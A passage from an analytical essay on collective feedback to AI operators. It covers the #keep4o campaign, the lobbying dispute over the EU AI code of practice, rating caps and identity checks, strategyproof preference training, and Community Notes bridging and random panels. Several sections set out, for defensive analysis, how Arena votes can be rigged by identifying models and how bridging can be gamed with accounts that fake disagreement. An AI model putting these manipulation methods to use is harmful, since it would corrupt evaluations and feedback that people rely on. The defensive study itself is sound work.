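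Wu (*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, 2026) followed the campaign for longer, collecting 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. The posts were sorted by GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of the disputed model. Of the posts clear enough to classify, 40% gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes to it.

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
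| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| Style and quality of the answers | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Wider social or ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personal help and shared history | 11% |

A post could give two reasons. Slightly more posts asked OpenAI to explain itself and take responsibility than asked it to keep or restore the model. Wu has so far checked only how posts were sorted by reason, using 200 posts. Small differences between categories therefore mean little.

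Nothing in either study suggests that most participants were fake, and many described their own experience in detail. But people who post under a campaign's hashtag have already taken a side, so neither study shows what most GPT-4o users wanted, let alone what ChatGPT's other users thought.

### Should OpenAI have given in?

Some users had built their work around GPT-4o, and others depended on it emotionally. A marketer in Arizona told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model had talked him out of a suicide attempt. Such people stood to lose far more from GPT-4o's retirement than the average user would gain, so there is good reason to give a small group more attention than its size alone would justify. They had also paid for the service, and OpenAI had promised them plenty of notice.

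The case against keeping GPT-4o is that it may have seriously harmed other users. A California judge consolidated 13 lawsuits against OpenAI involving ChatGPT users who killed themselves, attempted suicide, had mental breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone. The Human Line Project, a support group, says that most of the 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions it has collected involve GPT-4o. But GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, so it would probably appear in many such cases even if it were no more dangerous than other models.

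In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested the campaigners' claim that newer models had lost their empathy. They ran 14 scripted emotional conversations five times each with GPT-4o and two later models, and used an automated tool to score the answers out of 10.

| | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
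| Avoiding harmful advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4o was worse at recognising a crisis, especially early in a conversation with a child who was self-harming, where it scored 3.6 while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. But GPT-4o was better at avoiding harmful advice, so the newer models were not safer in every way.

The study does not refute the campaigners. It tested two small models, not the full GPT-5 or GPT-5.2 that replaced GPT-4o for paying users. People can also miss a model's style even when another model scores just as well for empathy, and OpenAI accepted that some users preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth".

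The campaign's size is also hard to interpret. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, OpenAI trained updates to GPT-4o on millions of comparisons in which users chose the answer they preferred. This training probably helped make the model so hard to give up. If training on approval can create attachment, a large protest against the model's removal shows how attached people are, but not whether the attachment is good for them. It would be just as wrong to assume that it is bad for them, since many described real benefits.

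The campaigners make a better case for a slow and predictable retirement than for keeping the model forever. Fifteen days is hard to reconcile with "plenty of notice", and a longer period would have given people time to move their work or find other support. Publishing the weights would be much riskier, because OpenAI could not withdraw the model or add safeguards once people had copied it.

This was mobilisation rather than capture. The campaign won six more months of access for paying users but then failed to win its main demand. OpenAI says the feedback also directly shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and led to controls for warmth and enthusiasm. A new petition, *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026), opposes the retirement of an older voice mode on 11 December and asks OpenAI to keep it alongside the new one, partly for accessibility.

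### Why small groups often win

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a small group with a lot at stake often organises better than a large one. Suppose a proposed safety rule would cost five AI developers $20 million each and benefit 100 million users by $2 each. The users would gain $200 million, twice what the developers would lose. But each developer has good reason to spend a million dollars fighting the rule, while no user has a financial reason to spend an hour defending it for $2. Users would also benefit if others did the work, so most will leave it to them.

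Olson argued that large groups usually need something extra to organise, such as compulsory membership or a benefit that only members receive. The #keep4o campaign had neither, but posting takes almost no effort and its members cared intensely. People GPT-4o might have harmed in future had no comparable campaign, because they could not know that they were the ones at risk. An operator who hears only from organised users will therefore tend to underestimate risks to people who don't expect them.

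Organising well does not by itself amount to capture. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss define regulatory capture as a process that repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards the interests of the regulated industry, through the industry's intent and action. To prove capture, a critic has to say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it towards the industry, and show that the industry sought this shift and plausibly caused it. They also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than no regulation would, from weak capture, which only reduces the benefits of regulation.

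The same standard works for a feedback channel. To apply it, an operator would have to know what users as a whole want or need, and then find that results repeatedly depart from it in one group's favour because of what that group did. The definition also covers influence without deception, such as the advantage developers gain from private testing on Arena.

In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee looked for this kind of influence in US agencies' consultations on proposed rules. They compared almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 rules with the changes agencies made afterwards. Agencies appeared to change rules in the direction business commenters wanted, but not in the direction other groups wanted. These were mostly obscure rules with around 50 comments each, so the result may not hold for famous disputes. Businesses may also have submitted better evidence,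 in which case some of the changes were improvements.

Other studies differ on how much influence participation brings. Marissa Martino Golden's *Interest Groups in the Rule-Making Process* (1998) found that businesses dominated the comments on most of the 11 rules it examined but did not have undue influence over the outcomes. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) studied 90 rules on toxic air pollution and found that industry had far more contact with the Environmental Protection Agency than public interest groups did. Much of this contact took place before the agency had published a draft, so a record of formal comments would not include it.

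### Who shaped the EU's code for AI models

A similar dispute arose over the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which covers models that can do many tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT. The code is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. According to EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice*, 13 independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, and the European Commission and the AI Board approved it in August 2025.

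In April 2025, during the drafting of the EU's AI Code of Practice, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl alleged that technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" and had weakened the rules (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). They said that firms including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI had privileged access (CADE, *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code*). A central complaint was that model developers had their own workshops with the experts who led the drafting.

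The Commission had announced these workshops when the process began in 2024. It reasoned that the developers were the main companies the code addressed, and it gave other participants plenary meetings, working groups and a chance to comment on each draft. Some in industry thought civil society had too much influence. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a lobbying paper in the German parliament's register, objected that members of civil society led the working groups and that the code risked being overly prescriptive.

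Under Carpenter and Moss's standard, the companies' intent is clear in at least one case. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". Some evidence also suggests that the text changed in the companies' favour. *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, by the human rights organisation WITNESS, lists what WITNESS and other groups saw as weaknesses in the third draft, including a retreat from requiring outside evaluation by default.

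It is harder to show that lobbying caused these changes or that the changes harmed the public. The US government had also objected to the code, and companies may have pointed out requirements that were unworkable. Meta refused to sign the final version, so it evidently did not get everything it wanted. The critics make a good case that access was unequal, but the evidence does not prove capture.

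Inviting everyone does not make access equal either. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that some participants praised the process as inclusive but found its speed and the technical knowledge required to be barriers. A large company can assign several lawyers to each draft, while a small charity may have one person with many other duties. An organiser could reduce this problem by allowing more time and paying for independent technical help. It could also publish minutes of every private meeting and state whose argument led to each change, so outsiders could check for influence.

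### Reasons and numbers

The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs US federal rulemaking, requires agencies to consider the relevant material people submit, and courts expect them to answer significant objections. Marcum and Paine, who both used to read public comments as federal officials, point out that the Act does not require agencies to consider how many people commented. They warn that a high total can hide the few comments that would help improve a rule, but they still see it as a rough indicator of public support or opposition.

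This principle works well for an AI company's written rules. If 5,000 people send the same letter against a rule on political satire and one lawyer points out that the rule contradicts another rule, the company has two arguments to answer. Faking a crowd achieves little, because copying an argument doesn't make it better. But the principle favours people who can afford to produce polished arguments, which may partly explain Yackee and Yackee's results. A company can compensate by having staff look for the problem behind a badly written complaint, and by asking people with relevant experience to explain what happened to them.

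Some disagreements remain after everyone has given their reasons. Whether a chatbot should joke about politicians by default is partly a matter of taste, and on such questions it is reasonable to care what most people prefer. The number of letters is a poor measure of what most people prefer, because it mostly reflects who organised. A survey of randomly chosen users would be a much better measure.

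Ratings fit the legal principle badly because a thumbs-down contains no argument. An operator who ignored how many people objected would have to ignore ratings altogether. However, a chatbot rating usually comes with a conversation, which can provide the missing reason. If a hundred coordinated users press thumbs-down on an answer about the dose of a medicine, the operator should correct the dose only if it is wrong, even if all hundred are sincere.

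Ratings of tone or personality can't be checked against a known right answer, so the operator needs to know how many users hold each view, and a real group should count in proportion to its size. The 10,000 people who agreed to press thumbs-down on the imaginary assistant lowered approval by six points, although they are 0.1% of its users. Even if all of them are dissatisfied, and 70% of them would otherwise have been satisfied, they should lower approval by only 0.07 points.

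Weighting a group in proportion to its size is right for estimating average satisfaction but can be wrong for deciding what to fix. If those 10,000 people are blind and an update has stopped the assistant from working with their screen readers, the operator should fix the fault regardless of the average. Someone has to read the conversations or ask the users what went wrong, because the problem can't be identified from the thumbs-down ratings alone.

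## Limiting the influence of one person or group

Suppose 104,000 people each rate the imaginary assistant once in a week. Another 2,000 people, who would otherwise have stayed silent, agree to give it ten thumbs-down each that same week.

| | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No campaign | 56,000 | 48,000 | 53.8% |
| Campaign, every rating counts | 56,000 | 68,000 | 45.2% |
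| Campaign, one rating per person | 56,000 | 50,000 | 52.8% |

Counting one rating per person removes nearly nine tenths of the damage to the overall score. It helps much less on a subject that only 1,000 people usually rate, because the 2,000 campaigners are still two thirds of the raters and can lower approval from 54% to 18%.

### Caps and rate limits

The operator can apply the cap by averaging each person's ratings, so that someone who gave nine thumbs-up and one thumbs-down counts as 0.9 of a satisfied user. In training, each of those ten ratings would get a tenth of the usual weight. Averaging is fairer than keeping only the first rating, which may not be typical. The cap is suitable for scores and training but not for the search for faults, because a few careful users can be enough to find them.

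A rate limit caps the number of ratings each person can submit. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* suggests basing the limit on ordinary users' activity, such as the median. A limit set at the median would be strict, since about half of honest users exceed it. A limit that only the busiest 1% reach would annoy far fewer people and still stop a script from voting all night.

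Both measures count accounts, not people. If each of the 2,000 campaigners opens ten accounts, approval falls to 45.2% again.

### Identity checks

Stricter checks make extra accounts more expensive, but they also exclude more honest people or require them to reveal more.

| Check | What an attacker needs for each extra account | Whom it excludes or exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Account age | Patience, or an old account to buy | New users, who may notice faults that regulars have learned to avoid |
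| Phone number | A prepaid plan | People who share a phone or have none |
| Payment | Another card or subscription | People who use the free version or have no bank card |
| Government ID | A forged or borrowed document | People without papers, and critics who need to stay anonymous |
| Personhood credential | A real person willing to lend or sell theirs | Anyone the issuer does not reach or recognise |

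Community Notes, the volunteer fact-checking system of the social network X, combines the two mildest checks. Members need an account active for at least six months, a verified phone number and no recent violations of X's rules (Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues, 2026, *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*). Keeping one phone-verified account costs about $3 a month, according to *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). At that price, the 18,000 extra accounts in the example would cost $54,000 a month, but the hundred accounts that could change the assistant's answers on an obscure subject would cost only $300. A phone check therefore protects the overall score much better than it protects answers on obscure subjects.

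Requiring a $20 subscription would raise the price of a hundred accounts to $2,000 a month. It would also limit feedback to people who can afford to pay, and they may want different things from the assistant than free users do.

Requiring government ID ties an account to a person more firmly than milder checks do, but it creates a serious privacy problem for chatbot users. The operator would hold a verified name with every rated conversation, including those about illnesses or political opinions.

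Personhood credentials are meant to let a website cap how much feedback each person gives without learning who they are. An issuer, such as a public office, checks that someone is a real person who has not already received a credential. The holder can then prove to a website that they are one distinct person. The website sees a code that stays the same on each visit, so it can apply the cap. Other websites see different codes, so they cannot combine their records. This only works if people everywhere can get a credential from an issuer they trust, and the cryptography does not stop holders from renting out their credentials.

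Identity checks only prevent one person from posing as many. They wouldn't stop 2,000 real people who agree to act together, and they shouldn't. They also wouldn't stop paid reviewers like those on Amazon, who use their own accounts.

An operator can test whether a verification check would distort the results by making it optional at first and comparing ratings from verified and unverified accounts. If the two groups differ by about the same amount every month, requiring the check would probably exclude people with different opinions. If a gap opens suddenly, fake accounts are a more likely cause.

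### Defences for model-voting sites

Researchers have tested several defences against rigged votes on Arena, using old votes from the site. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* divides the attacker's cost into three parts:

cost = accounts × price per account + actions × price per action + cost of the software that recognises models

Without any defences, an attacker needs only one account to manipulate the ranking. If the site requires a phone number and limits each account to 50 conversations a month, the attacker needs many more. In the simulation, moving the lowest-ranked model up four places took about 24,000 conversations, so doing it within a month would take 480 accounts, or $1,440 at $3 each. Moving the fifth-ranked model to first place took about 206,000 conversations, which would cost about $12,400. These costs would deter a prankster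 but not a company that expects to gain customers from a higher rank.

The site could also ignore votes on questions that someone has already used. The researchers estimated that this would add about $2.20 per action, because the attacker would have to retrain the software for each new question. That would bring the cheaper attack to more than $50,000. However, Min and colleagues found that retraining may be unnecessary. They tested their software on the live site's answers to questions it had never seen, and it correctly identified the model behind 22 to 30 of every 30 answers.

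Another defence looks for accounts whose votes differ from those of ordinary visitors. The site calculates how likely an honest visitor would be to vote as the account did, and flags the account if the result is among the least likely 1%. This caught attackers who voted at random whenever their target model was absent, but not those who followed the public ranking. The researchers therefore tried publishing a slightly altered ranking. An attacker who copies it will prefer the wrong models too often and stand out. More alteration makes attackers easier to catch, but it also reduces the accuracy of the ranking that visitors come to the site to see.

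Min and colleagues tested three defences and found limits to each:

- Suspending accounts that give the same response many times in a row removed 80% of the gain for attackers who abstained whenever their target was absent. Attackers can get around this by voting at random.
- A test for unusual voting caught their more efficient strategy at first. When attackers cast about 20% of their votes normally, the test caught only 20% of them, and they lost less than 15% of their gain.
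- Discarding votes against a clear favourite reduced the gain from nine or ten places to six or seven.

The last defence also discards honest votes. If one model is expected to beat another 75% of the time, a filter set at 70% keeps all the favourite's wins and deletes all its losses. The site's operators would then have trouble noticing that they had overrated the favourite.

At the time of the study, Arena already had bot protection and rate limits and was adding logins and a test to tell people from bots. These measures make an attack more expensive but not impossible, since someone with enough money can hire real people to vote.

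### Means, trimmed means and medians

An operator can also combine ratings using a rule that is less sensitive to extreme scores, such as the trimmed mean or the median. Suppose eight people score an answer 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 9 out of 10, and a hostile group then adds zeros. The trimmed mean drops the lowest 20% and the highest 20% of the scores, rounding each down to a whole number of scores, and averages the rest. The median is the middle score.

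| Zeros added | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 5.6 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 6.0 |
| 9 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 0 |

The median resists manipulation best while most raters are honest, but it fails completely once honest raters lose their majority. It would not help on the small subject where campaigners are two thirds of the raters.

The median and trimming both work badly with thumbs-up/thumbs-down ratings. The median only shows which side has the majority, so 51% approval looks the same as 99%. Trimming can remove the ratings of people with a real problem. If 8% of the ratings are thumbs-down from blind users whose screen readers have stopped working, dropping the lowest 10% deletes all of those users' ratings.

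Another advantage of the median is that nobody gains by exaggerating. Someone who thinks an answer deserves an 8 can raise the mean by giving it a 10, but doing so doesn't change a median of 6. A rule is strategyproof if nobody can get a result they prefer by misreporting their opinion. The median is strategyproof when people score something on a single scale and each wants the result to be as close as possible to their honest score.

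Limiting a group's influence is harder when people choose between several answers. In a Borda count with three answers, each voter gives two points to their favourite, one to the next and none to the last. Suppose three voters prefer A, then B, then C, and two prefer B, then A, then C. A wins by 8 points to 7. If the two B supporters falsely rank A last, A drops to 6 points and B wins with 7.

According to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a result from the 1970s, voters can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences under any sensible voting rule with three or more options. A strategyproof rule, which never allows this, must either always follow one particular voter or choose only between two options fixed in advance. The theorem matters for AI because ordinary preference training combines conflicting opinions in much the same way as the Borda count, a voting rule to which the theorem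 applies.

### What honest ratings cost in accuracy

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) works out what the theorem implies for preference training. In its model, each answer has measurable features, and each rater gives every feature a weight. One example has two raters and two answers. If we call the features warmth and accuracy, the first rater cares only about warmth and the second only about accuracy.

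| | Answer A (warmth 0.5, accuracy 0.5) | Answer B (warmth 0.75, accuracy 0) |
|---|---|---|
| First rater, honest | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Second rater, honest | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1 | 0.75 |
| First rater, pretending to dislike accuracy | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total with the pretence | 0.5 | 0.75 |

If both raters are honest, training towards the highest total leads to answer A. If the first rater pretends to dislike accuracy, training leads to answer B, which raises that rater's real satisfaction from 0.5 to 0.75 and lowers the other's from 0.5 to zero. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, one dishonest rater can make the trained model almost worthless to the group.

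With *k* raters, a fully strategyproof method may achieve only 1/*k* of the satisfaction that the best possible model would, or 1% with 100 raters. This follows from the theorem, because a method that always obeys one rater may do the opposite of what everyone else wants, and a method that chooses between two fixed answers may have only useless ones to choose from. This is a worst case, however, and following one rater does little harm in a group that mostly agrees.

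The researchers therefore propose a method that is almost strategyproof. It estimates every rater's weights separately and takes the median weight for each feature. Suppose five raters give accuracy weights of 0, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 1. Both the mean and the median are 0.5. If the first rater reports −1 instead of 0, the mean falls to 0.3 but the median stays at 0.5. Because the weights are only estimates, the method also judges each possible model by the least favourable weights that fit the data.

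If *d* is the number of features and *n* the number of comparisons each rater makes, the most anyone can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to √(*d*/*n*). Leaving out constants and some smaller factors, the loss of quality is at most about

√(*d*/*k*) + *k*√(*d*/*n*)

The first part comes from using a median, which ignores how strongly people feel. It remains even if everyone makes unlimited comparisons, and halving it takes four times as many raters. The second part comes from errors in estimating each person's weights. It grows with the number of raters, so if the operator doubles the number of raters, each rater has to make four times as many comparisons to keep this part the same.

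Paid raters could each make hundreds of comparisons, but ordinary users will not, judging by Google's developers, who left about one rating for every two people in nine weeks. The guarantee also holds only if training can adjust each feature independently, which is doubtful for qualities such as warmth and flattery. It covers one person lying alone, but a group that forms a majority can still set the median.

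### How Community Notes rewards agreement across sides

Community Notes takes a different approach called bridging, which looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. Volunteers write short notes on misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X's core model predicts every rating as

predicted rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

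- μ is the general level of ratings across all raters and notes.
- *i*ᵤ is the rater's generosity, which is high for people who call most notes helpful.
- *i*ₙ is the note's helpfulness once the model has accounted for everything else.
- *f*ᵤ is the rater's viewpoint and *f*ₙ is the note's, both on the same line with zero in the middle. Their product is positive when rater and note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides.

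The software learns viewpoints from the ratings, without labels for who is left-wing or right-wing, and places people who judge the same notes alike close together. It looks for values that predict the ratings well, but penalizes large values five times as heavily for generosity and helpfulness as for viewpoint. So when a shared viewpoint can explain a note's support, the model attributes the support to viewpoint instead of helpfulness. X publishes a note if its helpfulness is at least 0.40, its viewpoint is between −0.5 and 0.5, and it passes several further checks.

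Suppose 40 people rate each of two notes. For simplicity, every rater has average generosity and a viewpoint of either +1 or −1, and μ is 0.17, about its value in X's data.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Found helpful on the + side | 32 of 32 | 14 of 20 |
| Found helpful on the − side | 0 of 8 | 14 of 20 |
| Found helpful overall | 80% | 70% |
| Viewpoint (*f*ₙ) | 0.52 | 0 |
| Helpfulness (*i*ₙ) | 0.26 | 0.43 |
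| Published | No | Yes |

Note A would win an ordinary vote. But its average rating is 1 on one side and 0 on the other, so the midpoint is 0.5, however many people on each side rate it. Subtracting μ leaves 0.33, which the penalties reduce to 0.26. Note A therefore fails, and would still fail if another thousand people from the + side called it helpful. Note B averages 0.7 on both sides, which leaves 0.53 before the penalties and 0.43 after them.

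The penalty on helpfulness also holds back notes with few ratings. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that the penalty has the same effect as starting every note with about nine imaginary ratings that add nothing to its score. If only 20 people had rated note B, with the same split of ratings, its helpfulness would have been 0.37 and X would not have published it.

### Most notes never appear

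*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that, up to January 2025, X had published 8.3% of all submitted notes, with an average delay of 26 hours. Most people who will ever see a post have usually seen it by then. Meta, which uses a version of the same system, publishes about 6%. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) found that, in data from June 2026, X had published 10.85% of the notes with at least five ratings.

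Many notes fail because they get too few ratings, not because people dislike them. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 unpublished notes that failed only the helpfulness test. A third had good enough ratings but too few of them, and waiting rarely helped. Of those at least 180 days old, 69% received no further ratings that counted after the third day.

Laprevotte proposes publishing a note if its support is at least as strong and its opposition at least as weak as those of several notes X has already published. On 857,256 past notes, this rule would have published 35,945 that X did not. A random sample of raters liked these about as much as the notes that only X published. But the rule would have missed a quarter of the notes X published. It would have published the notes that both rules selected a median of 0.9 hours sooner, a small gain compared with a delay of 26 hours.

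Bridging also works much better on some subjects than on others. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X published 27.2% of notes about scams but only 7.4% of those about elections and 6.3% of those about Israel and Gaza. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, also found that before the November 2026 US midterms, Community Notes had failed to flag 93.1% of the false election claims the company checked, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). Because bridging requires agreement, it will publish the smallest share of notes on the subjects people disagree about most, even when a claim is plainly false.

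A single line may also be too simple to represent how people disagree. When Andreou and Sirivianos placed each rater on two lines instead of one, their model predicted ratings better. They interpret the second line as trust in institutions such as health agencies. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and hardly divided the political sides, X had published 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement on the second line, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. Whether X should publish more of the latter is a matter of judgment, because many people found them unhelpful.

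X publishes a smaller share of notes in small languages, mainly because too few people rate them. Greek notes typically had 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes, and X published 7.76% of the Greek notes. After adjusting for the number of ratings, the researchers put the Greek rate at 11.68%, slightly above the overall rate.

### A few raters and writers do most of the work

About 20% of Community Notes raters gave 80% of the 184 million ratings that Nudo and colleagues analysed. The most active tenth also took sides more consistently than other raters when rating notes on posts by Democrats and Republicans. The researchers then reran X's published code without the busiest raters. Removing just ten of about 1.3 million raters would have kept 4,587 of the 152,565 published notes (3%) from appearing.

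This result shows how much depends on a few people, but it does not show that the ten raters were biased. Removing them also removed many ratings, and notes with few ratings tend to fail. The simulation also allowed old notes to change status, although X normally locks a note's status after two weeks. Nudo and colleagues suggest capping each rater's activity or giving the busiest raters less weight. As a related safeguard, X recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters and requires more ratings for any note that then scores too low.

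Note writing is also concentrated. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025) reports that, since 2024, 1% of authors have written 36% of the notes that raters found helpful. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) reports that one account, apparently automated, had written 33,186 notes, mostly about cryptocurrency scams and similar fraud.

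Eight AI bots now write half of X's Community Notes, according to a headline on Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker*. X itself runs the six that dominate, as DiResta (2026) reports in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*. People still decide which notes appear, but a company that supplies many of the notes has considerable influence over which posts get one. X requires AI writers to qualify for entry and bases the number of notes they may submit on how often their earlier notes succeeded, according to a summary of Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), *Community-driven API and AI writer design for openly scaling Community Notes*. This quota restrains careless newcomers more than a flat cap would, but it also lets already successful writers submit more.

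### Pretending to disagree

Bridging is harder to manipulate than a simple vote because extra support from one side counts for little. But the software infers people's viewpoints only from their past ratings, so a group can build up accounts that appear to disagree and later have them all support the same note. Selvam and colleagues, a team from Stanford and X, found that fewer than ten ratings from such accounts could lift up to 10.7% of lower-scoring notes above the helpfulness threshold. They estimated the cost at about $30 per note, nearly all of it for phone-verified accounts. They tested only the core model, offline and without X's other safeguards.

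Some of those safeguards deal with this kind of attack. X looks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes together, and a note needs at least four helpful ratings from each side. The researchers also added a check, which X now uses. It calculates a separate score from ratings that X requested from contributors and blocks the note if this score differs too much from the ordinary one. Attackers can no longer rely on rating the note they have chosen, because X decides whom to ask. If X asked 1% of contributors about each note, an attacker would need a hundred times as many accounts, raising the cost from about $30 to about $3,000.

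Blocking a note on X may be easier than getting one published, since a note needs support from both sides. In simulations by Truong and colleagues, hostile raters making up 5% to 20% of all raters could hide nearly all the helpful notes they targeted, while other notes appeared as usual. X normally ignores raters who often disagree with the final results, but this filter failed once there were enough hostile raters to change those results. The simulations used X's code from June 2025 and invented raters, so they don't show how well the current safeguards would work.

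The formula can also produce odd results when nobody is cheating. A "helpful" rating counts as 1, and a note needs to average at least 0.4 above what its raters would usually give. If a very generous rater who usually gives about 0.7 calls a note helpful, that rating is only 0.3 above the rater's usual score. Laprevotte points out that such a rating can push a borderline note below the threshold even though the rater supported it. Selvam and colleagues found that, in rare cases, a "not helpful" rating can raise a note's score.

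### Using bridging for feedback on AI

A chatbot operator can't apply this formula directly to thumbs ratings. Community Notes can measure which raters tend to disagree because many people rate the same note. Usually only one person sees a given chatbot answer, so the operator would have to show the same answers to many people, or group similar answers and accept that people may be reacting to different things.

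Bridging works better for written rules, because everyone can judge the same proposal. An AI company could ask users to rate twenty possible changes to its rule on political satire and give priority to the ones supported by people with opposing views. Bridging would be a poor way to find faults that affect only one group, such as blind users, because everyone else may be satisfied whatever their politics.

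The company would also have to decide what happens when no proposal gets enough support. On X, a post then stays up without a note. For an AI company, the existing rule would stay in force, so disagreement among users would favour whoever wrote that rule, usually the company.

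## Checking open feedback against randomly chosen panels

A random panel is a group chosen at random from a defined population and asked for its judgment. Suppose the imaginary assistant's operator selects 1,000 of its 10 million users this way and all 1,000 answer. If 70% of users are satisfied, the panel's estimate will usually be within 3 points of that, because the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000), or 2.8 points. The open channel's estimate was 16 points too low, even with 104,000 ratings.

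A group also can't change a panel's result just by turning up in greater numbers, because people can join only by invitation.

### Drawing lots and rotating members

Political scientists call selection by lot "sortition". Its best-known use is in citizens' assemblies, where ordinary people discuss a public question and make recommendations. Ireland's assembly led to the legalisation of abortion in 2018, and the German-speaking community of Belgium set up a permanent chamber chosen by lot in 2019, according to *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020).

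A plain lottery can produce a lopsided panel if the panel is small. If half of all users are under 35, about one in 24 panels of 20 people will have five or fewer members from one of the two age groups. The operator can prevent this with stratified selection, which divides the population into groups and draws members from each in proportion to its size. On a panel of 1,000, stratifying by age hardly improves the estimate of approval. Even if 80% of younger users and 60% of older ones approve, the margin of error is about 2.8 points with or without stratification.

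An operator can't stratify by every combination of traits, because the number of groups grows exponentially with the number of traits (*Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation*, 2024). Five traits with four categories each make 1,024 combinations, more than the panel has members. Organisers can instead set a quota for each trait and let software pick a panel that meets all the quotas. One older procedure gave some people less than half the chance of selection they would have in an equal lottery. *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) spreads the chances as evenly as possible over all the panels that meet the quotas. On real assembly lotteries, this method also did well on combinations of traits and on quotas that nobody had set.

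A permanent feedback channel needs a panel that lasts. With rotation, the operator replaces some members on a schedule, for example 100 of 1,000 each month, so that everyone serves for ten months. Keeping most of the members makes changes in opinion easier to measure. If the operator drew a new panel every month, the margin of error for a change in approval would be 4.0 points. If 90% of members stay and their answers in consecutive months have a correlation of 0.8, it falls to

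1.96 × √(2 × 0.21/1,000 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.8)) = 2.1 points

Regular replacement also gives outsiders less time to find and win over the people who are serving.

### Refusals, drop-outs and experienced members

Most people decline to serve on a panel, and typically only 2% to 5% of those contacted for citizens' assemblies are willing. If 70% of all users are satisfied with the assistant, but 3% of satisfied users and 4% of dissatisfied users accept, the panel will show 64% approval. That six-point error is twice the margin of error, and weighting by age or country may correct little of it, as with volunteers.

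Refusals also help organised groups. If everyone accepted invitations, a panel of 1,000 would include about one of the 10,000 users, one in a thousand, who agreed to press thumbs-down every week. But if those users always accept and other users accept 3% of the time, the group will hold about 32 seats. By always answering "dissatisfied", its members can lower approval by about 2 points, compared with 6 points on the open channel. An operator should therefore spend money on reminders and payment for panel members before enlarging the panel.

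Some panel members then leave. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) reports that 685 of about 1,000 participants in OpenAI's 2025 consultation returned for a follow-up. If dissatisfied members leave faster than satisfied ones, measured approval rises even if nobody changes their mind, as with users who stop rating. But the operator knows what the members who left thought when they joined, which it doesn't know about users who never rate. It can give more weight to remaining members whose first answers matched those of the members who left, assuming that both groups' opinions have changed in the same way.

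Reserve members can also fill the gaps. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) studied how to choose them, using data from two organisations that run assemblies. The reserves should include more people from the groups most likely to drop out, since a reserve list that mirrors the panel will run out of those people first.

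Members may also become less like other users the longer they serve. Someone who has judged a chatbot every week for a year will probably notice flattery sooner than someone who uses it to plan meals. Surveys have a similar problem with professional respondents, who take many surveys. *Public opinion trends in American society* notes that the long-running American National Election Studies and General Social Survey avoid this problem by drawing fresh samples. With a rotating panel, the operator can compare new members with experienced ones in the same month. An estimate from only 100 new members has a margin of error of 9 points, so the operator would have to combine several months of results.

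### AI systems that answer surveys

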